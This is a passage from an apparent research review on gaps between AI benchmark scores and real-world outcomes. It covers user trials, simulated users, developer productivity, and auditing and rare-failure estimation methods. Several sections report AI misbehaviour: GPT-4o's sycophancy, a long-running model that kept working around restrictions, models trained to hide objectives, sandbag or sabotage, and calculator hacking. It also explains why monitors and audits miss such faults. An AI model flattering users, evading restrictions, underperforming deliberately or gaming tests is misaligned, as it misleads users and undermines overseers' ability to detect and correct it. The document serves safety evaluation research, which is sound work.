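The first loss occurred because participants left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of those conversations led to a correct final answer. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed,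 38.7% were correct, so they were little better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

The models' ranking also changes from row to row. Command R+ did worst alone and mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, but its users' answers included the fewest relevant conditions. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to treat the first row as a ranking of how useful the models are to patients.

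The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for the choice of a level of care, which does not have this problem.

The researchers also compared these results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among users. The models in this trial are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether patients would benefit.

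### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same gap matters for safety when the users are potential attackers. Developers worry that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to see whether this knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

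In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models were the leading ones of June to August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added near the end. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

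Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with models grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 monitored steps. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

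So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They overestimated the completion rate with models about fivefold, but the 2.25-fold increase they predicted from using models is within the trial's uncertainty range.

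Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks mislead here because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to them, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Better training might have helped more, although heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests, so the trial does not estimate how much the public product would have helped. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for later models or for models combined with specialised tools.

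### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many test suites use a language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated the medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

The simulated patients' scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. For relevant conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores. For the level of care, the slope of human accuracy against simulated accuracy was 0.33 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean that the two rose point for point. The simulated patients were always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, so this slope means roughly that people were 33 percentage points more accurate where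 the simulation always succeeded than where it always failed. That is some predictive value, but it comes from only ten scenarios, and the slopes for the other two models could be zero.

Two 2026 studies made similar comparisons for AI customer-service agents. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

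The simulators were easier to serve than people because they were polite, gave their details at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. *UserProxyBench* (2026) examines a related fault, in which a simulated user volunteers information that the agent was supposed to ask for, such as a phone number. The agent's score can stay the same even though the agent no longer has to do part of the task.

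Making a simulator more lifelike in some respects can make it less accurate in others. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to imitate the human habits they had found, it behaved more like a human in some ways, but its error in predicting the agent's success rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried this on only 50 tasks, and better instructions might still work.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, with simulated customers and with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

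The averages differ only slightly because larger errors partly cancel. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the researchers classified tasks from only five runs, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better in the next five. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, since the average for all the retail tasks in simulation was above 60%.

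The agent's success rate with people also differed by dialect. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test with one kind of simulated customer cannot match both rates.

Each study used only one agent in its human trial, so the studies show that simulated users can give the wrong rate, but not that simulated users would rank two agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For safety tests, even the direction of the error is uncertain. A patient, polite simulator may make an agent look more competent, but it may also miss failures that only an angry or confused person would provoke.

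### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model must fix each problem in a way that passes the project's automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers also have to accept the change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

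Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68%, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. Even after this adjustment, the rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

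The gap depends heavily on the adjustment, and without it the gap is 35 points. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50% at METR's baseline, but it would be 62% if the true human rate were 55%, or 42% if it were 81%.

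Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study shows that passing the tests is a poor predictor of whether a model's first attempt will be accepted, but most people do not use these models for a single attempt.

### Time saved on real projects

Even accepted code doesn't show whether a model saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR and other experts had not expected this, partly because leading models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

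The result describes models from February to June 2025, and METR soon tried to update it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero.

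METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. Suppose that all tasks would take equally long without AI, and that developers withhold the third on which AI would halve the time. If AI saves 6% on the rest, the trial will find a saving of 6% when the true saving is about 21%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this concern in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

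Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks but depend on respondents' estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. METR's staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of value.

By late 2026, the claims were much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff told METR they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. METR also found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The two figures measure different things, and the benchmark figure covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. Even so,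 they give no reason to expect that a 12-fold gain in personal productivity would make models improve 12 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine these claims closely.

METR has since tried a design in which developers don't choose their tasks. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence of progress between the two models on that task. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot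 doesn't measure the total benefit of using AI, and a single task chosen by researchers may not represent real work.

### What a score leaves out

A benchmark score measures a model under fixed conditions. The outcomes in these studies also depend on who uses the model, how they work and the standard for accepting the result. A patient may omit a symptom, a novice may not recognise a wrong answer, and a maintainer may reject code that works. To predict such outcomes, a developer has to specify who will use the model, for which tasks, and who decides whether it succeeded.

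The acceptance standard can be doubtful too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people playing customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The scoring program may have been too strict about the final database, but a customer who cannot see the database may believe that a refund went through when it did not. A suite could predict the program's scores well and the customers' judgements badly, or the reverse.

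None of the measured gaps can be used as a fixed correction to newer models' test scores. The medical trial was published 16 months after data collection ended, and by then developers had released several generations of models. A better model might ask patients for the symptoms they leave out, which would narrow the gap, or it might improve only on exams, which would widen it. METR's maintainer study is one of the few that can compare successive models. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). Maintainers may also change what they accept as AI writes and reviews more of their code.

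## Failures that evaluation suites missed

An evaluation suite can miss a fault entirely because nobody wrote a test for it, the evaluator overlooked it, or it was too rare to appear in testing. A missed fault leaves no figure for later work to correct, unlike a benchmark result that overstates how often maintainers accept a model's code. The relevant measure is sensitivity, the share of real faults that a test detects, but it is hard to estimate because nobody has a full list of the faults in a released model.

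### Incidents

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model's replies clearly more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

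OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Results from the offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. The safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and studying their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour had also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged.

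No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet turned that work into a pre-launch check.

The A/B test is the most instructive of these misses because it used real people with real requests and would have passed any distributional check. Its weakness was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added such ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to please its users will do well on a test of whether they are pleased, so the test repeated the error introduced in training.

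OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers who felt uneasy about the update, and it has committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good. That may be wise, but one case cannot show how well testers' unease predicts problems. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

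OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had so far used the model only internally, and during limited, monitored use by staff it took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. This one often kept looking for a way around the restriction, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

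Short tests are poorly suited to finding models that get round restrictions, because the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the number of turns in a conversation. If the chance is 1% per attempt, a model will get round a restriction in about 5% of tests that allow five attempts and 63% of those that allow a hundred. A developer who extends a model's working time can therefore make a rare failure common without changing the model's disposition.

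OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then restored limited access. The company reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production.

This is one of the few public claims that a safety suite predicted the direction of a change in real use. But OpenAI gives no figures for it, and it introduced the new monitor and user controls in the same period, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI also replayed a small set of the original cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only those that OpenAI judged to be low severity. The replay tested the safeguards on the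 kind of case that had prompted them, so it helps show whether they fix known failures but does not estimate how many new kinds of failure they would catch.

Passing an evaluation is also no longer clear evidence that a model is aligned if the developer has trained the model against that evaluation. In an Alignment Forum comment about a system card, nostalgebraist describes a developer running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to steer its training until the model passes most of them. Any model released in this way will pass its tests by construction.

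How much evidence is lost depends on what the extra training does. Suppose that 10% of candidate models have a serious flaw, and that a test detects the flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the developer discards every model that fails, about 2% of the models it releases will be flawed. If it instead retrains the failing models until they pass, and half of them lose the flaw while the other half only learn to pass, 6% of its releases will be flawed. That is still better than the 10% it would get by releasing every model untested, but the developer needs a second test, kept out of training, to find out which retrained models still have the flaw.

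Incidents like these, or like GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, prove that suites miss faults but do not show what share they miss. Calculating that share also requires the number of faults that tests caught before release, which developers rarely publish, and the number that nobody has noticed yet. A company with two public incidents may have caught 98 other faults or none. Incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of missed faults. GPT-4o's sycophancy was noticed within days because it appeared in everyday conversations with a very large number of users. A fault that users enjoy, or that affects very few of them, may never become an incident.

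### Planted faults

When the total number of faults is unknown, researchers can plant faults themselves, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose, and count how often evaluators find them without knowing what they are.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early game of this kind. Anthropic first taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the models that score replies during training, have 52 biases that Anthropic had invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which showed that it was pursuing high scores in general. Anthropic also trained it not to admit this aim.

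Three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective by finding the few training documents that described the biases. The fastest team needed only one researcher for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic cautions that a real fault may not trace back to a small set of documents, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, which an auditor of a new release would not know. The game included no sound model, so there was no way to measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

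*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared three benign models and two that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some capability tests. The team also gave the models distracting habits, such as double negatives, that might look suspicious. An auditing team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It flagged all three benign models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so it was right about one model in five.

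The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer could still use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from one auditing team and ten models, some of which came from a practice game.

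*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on its own release process. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to judge the results and identified all five models correctly.

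The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but its overall report and the average scores did not reflect this evidence. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which masked the saboteurs' worst actions. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An average can therefore be a poor summary of a rare and severe fault, even when the suite has recorded it.

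Each of these games involved only a handful of models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, training each behaviour in four ways to produce 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

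The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

These averages combine widely different success rates. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and its deference to users in 17. When the agent could also read conversations generated by Petri, its successes on deference rose to 41, but those on animal welfare fell to 37 because it tended to follow up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. Repeating an audit helps when each attempt has a moderate chance of success, but much less when the auditor nearly always finds some faults and nearly always misses others.

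How researchers planted a fault mattered as much as the choice of tool. When they trained the model on documents describing its behaviour and used the weaker of two methods to stop it confessing, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on average across tools. When they trained the model on example conversations and used the stronger method, the average fell to 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of fault and how the model acquired it, and nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles the next release.

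### How much the planted-fault studies support

In July 2026 Alexa Pan argued at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, that there is only weak evidence that pre-release alignment assessments are reliable, and the published numbers support this view.

Treutlein and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side, because they tested a lightweight version of a process that a developer really uses. The auditor found all three sabotaging models, even though some of them committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. But three successes are compatible with a wide range of detection rates. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Treutlein and colleagues also claim only that their audit would detect overt sabotage. They did not test models that hide their aims, recognise an audit, or do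 slightly worse work in ways that look like honest mistakes.

Evaluations may not need to catch every fault, because developers also monitor models in limited use before releasing them widely. OpenAI's evaluations of its long-running model missed the problem, but monitoring found it while few people had access. This is a good argument for releasing models in stages, but anyone who makes it accepts Pan's point about the evaluations themselves. Monitoring during limited use also works best for faults that appear early and often.

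Another possible reply is that planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues give some support for this. They trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it and auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that learned to underperform by accident might reveal this in its reasoning. The team that built the models was also trying to defeat the auditors, which developers do not try to do in ordinary training.

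There are at least as many reasons to expect these games to be easier than real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. Auditors in most of these games also know there is a fault to look for. In AuditBench every model has one, so an agent that always guesses is never penalised for a false alarm.

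Audits seem much more likely to catch a model's flaw when the model readily talks about it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited "model organisms", the field's term for models with planted faults. These were models for clinical tasks that had been given biases about race, sex or age. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often audits by conversation alone succeeded (a correlation of 0.79). Some of this may reflect the strength of the bias, since a strongly biased model would probably both mention it more and be easier to catch. Even so, a detection rate measured on models that readily state their flaws could be far too high for models that rarely do.

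Error seeding, a method from software engineering, uses planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain. If auditors find 35.5% of the planted faults and five natural ones in the same search, the method estimates about 14 natural faults in all, nine of them undetected. This assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find. If auditors find natural faults only half as easily as planted ones, the estimate should be about 28. The planted-fault studies have not yet measured how easily auditors find natural faults relative to planted ones. Doing so would require a set of natural faults that auditors had not seen, with a record of which audits had missed them.

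### What zero failures can show

Auditors search for faults by any means that might reveal them. To find out how often a fault occurs, a developer has to sample, and ordinary sampling fails for very rare faults.

If a failure has probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent conversations is $1-(1-p)^n$. A developer who tests a million conversations therefore has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

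The limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials follows from setting the chance of seeing no failures to one in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million trials without a failure. People already send language models billions of queries daily, and the last column below shows why such rates matter at one billion messages a day.

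| True failure rate | Chance of appearing in a million trials | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Failures per billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million | 10 |

The rule holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If it detects only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so a developer whose grader misses half the failures needs twice as many clean trials for the same limit. Detection rates were low in the planted-fault studies, which suggests that graders may also miss failures, although finding a hidden habit is a different task from recognising a bad reply.

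In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out that developers report zero failures from small samples. One study of training against scheming found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930. A count of zero can also hide whether training worked. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write a security-sensitive comparison correctly. The versions before and after training typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts each, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to confirm that training had made the mistake rarer.

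### Extrapolating from small samples

Developers can sometimes estimate how likely a rare failure is before it happens, because a prompt that has never produced a bad reply still has some probability of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for a few hundred prompts and study how it grows among the riskiest.

Let $p_n$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert $p_n$ to a score, $\psi_n=-\log(-\log p_n)$. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that this score should rise in a straight line with $\log n$ for sufficiently extreme prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

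If the riskiest prompt in a set fails once in $10^n$ tries, the exponent $n$ shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in $10^8$ tries and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in $10^6$, so the exponent falls by a quarter. The method then predicts one failure in $10^{4.5}$ tries for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and one in about $10^{3.4}$, or roughly 2,400, for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts would thus have a warning about a failure they had never seen.

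To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a small set of requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a larger set would be, then compared the forecast with the actual result. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all set sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was about 50-fold. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

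For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, because this took little computation. In a smaller check using sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted three times in four whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast misaligned actions, but with multiple-choice questions, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider a poor guide to what agents do.

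The forecasts cover deployments at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and these deployments were simulated with prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that real requests have the same distribution as the test prompts, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses. The extrapolation can also fail when the distribution stays the same. If one prompt in 50,000 triggers a fault through a different mechanism, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten riskiest prompts in the test would not reveal the fault.

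Measuring a small failure probability for even one prompt is expensive, and Jones and colleagues relied on the fixed sentence partly for this reason. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way. They alter a model's activations to produce an unsafe version $q$ that misbehaves often, sample $k$ replies $x_i$ from it, and reweight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

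$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful reply 10% of the time and the original would write it once in 100,000 tries, each copy counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues first showed that testing a single reply per prompt can miss harmful behaviour. On 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% when giving only their most likely reply. Over 10,000 replies per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%. The reweighted estimates generally agreed with these counts while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

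However, the comparison left out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 replies, because there was nothing to compare, so it tested the method only down to failure rates of about one in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues report an estimated rate of five in a trillion, which would take too many replies to check by counting failures.

The researchers also reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models, and found that the probability of harm could change by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the riskiest rewording of the five-in-a-trillion request had an estimated 0.15% probability of harm. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to favour overestimates, but when the researchers sampled from some of the riskiest rewordings, they soon got harmful replies. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide even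 to the risk of the same request in different words.

Averages over many prompts should be steadier. Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for estimation and 70% to stand in for deployment, and used the smaller part to predict how likely a large set of prompts was to contain a very risky one. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both parts, so the "unseen" prompts closely resembled ones the researchers had already measured.

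### When the amplified model fails differently

Importance sampling also depends on the unsafe version making the same mistakes as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues show what happens otherwise. They work with a model before and after safety training, and exaggerate the difference between them in the unsafe direction until failures become common. They then estimate the rare rate in two ways from about a thousand labelled outputs. One is importance sampling. The other is extrapolation, which uses

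$$\log P(\beta)\approx\log P(\alpha)+(\beta-\alpha)\,s$$

where $\alpha$ is the exaggerated setting, $\beta$ is the real one and $s$ is the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes at $\alpha$. Ordinarily one would need several measurements to find $s$. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that it equals the average change in the log-probability of the failing outputs, which they can compute from the failures already in hand.

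Across 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, extrapolation came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37. Importance sampling also did well on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, but it sometimes failed badly on longer pieces of code. In one task its estimate was 77 times too low, because the exaggerated model had written none of the faulty programs that the real one writes. The margin of error was also far too narrow to include the true rate. An auditor would have had no warning, since only the direct count showed which programs were missing.

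Extrapolation came within a factor of 1.3 of that rate, but its estimate was eight times too low for another and five times too high for a third. It fails when the relationship it relies on changes between the exaggerated setting and the real one. Both methods used the same outputs but rest on different assumptions, so a large disagreement between them is a useful warning. Agreement is less reassuring, particularly because the evidence comes from one small model and a few coding tasks.

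Outside evaluators cannot use either method on a closed model, because both require access to its internal probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They generate prompts from a random mathematical process, keep the tenth or so that produce the most extreme replies, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If they keep a tenth at each of three stages and 20% of the last group exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2$, or one in 5,000. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. However, the estimate applies to prompts from that random process and changes if the process does, and they warn against reading it as the rate in deployment.

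A developer with access to real traffic could combine these ideas by taking a random sample of real conversation openings and estimating the small failure probability for each one. This would greatly reduce the number of replies the developer needs to sample, but not the number of openings. Suppose that one opening in 10,000 contains something that makes the model fail 10% of the time, for an overall rate of one in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 openings has a 90% chance of including none of these. The developer would then miss the fault even if it knew exactly how the model responds to all 1,000, and could find it only by sampling more openings.

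## How insurers validate simulated scenario sets

Insurers also have to estimate losses too rare to appear in their records. A company that covers homes in Florida needs enough money for a hurricane season worse than any it has paid for. It uses a scenario set, a large collection of simulated events or market paths from which it computes possible losses. Regulators often require insurers to validate a scenario set before using it to determine prices or capital, and their rules describe the checks in detail.

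### From simulated storms to a loss curve

A catastrophe model simulates thousands of years of hurricanes, earthquakes or other disasters. A hurricane model generates the storms in each simulated year, with their paths and strengths. It then estimates the wind at each insured building and the resulting damage, and applies the terms of the policies. If a storm does $32,000 of damage to a house whose owner bears the first $8,000, the insurer pays the other $24,000. Adding up these payments for every building and every storm in a simulated year gives the insurer's loss for that year.

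After simulating 10,000 years, the insurer has 10,000 annual losses. It uses their average as the starting point for the price of cover. It also sorts all the losses by size to find the rare ones, which produces a loss curve.

| Position among 10,000 annual losses | Chance of a loss at least this large in any year | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000th largest | 10% | one-in-10-year loss |
| 100th largest | 1% | one-in-100-year loss |
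| 50th largest | 0.5% | one-in-200-year loss |
| 10th largest | 0.1% | one-in-1,000-year loss |

A one-in-200-year loss has the same 0.5% chance every year, so two can occur in consecutive years. The curve uses annual totals because several moderate storms can cost as much as one severe one. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a public panel that reviews hurricane models, includes a 125-year storm record in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). Two or more hurricanes reached Florida in 20 of those years.

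### Simulated markets

When life insurers and pension providers promise savers a minimum return, low interest rates or falling share prices can make that promise very expensive. These firms use an economic scenario generator, software that simulates future paths of interest rates, share prices, inflation and other variables. At each step, the generator adds an expected change and a random shock to each variable's current value.

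*Understanding the Connection between Real-World and Risk-Neutral Scenario Generators* (Strommen, 2022) explains that the two kinds of generator solve different problems. A real-world generator simulates what may actually happen, so that a company can estimate how bad things could get and how likely that is. A risk-neutral, or market-consistent, generator helps to price something that nobody trades, such as a guarantee inside a pension, in line with the prices of similar things that are traded. In its scenarios every investment grows on average at the risk-free interest rate, which gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in reality.

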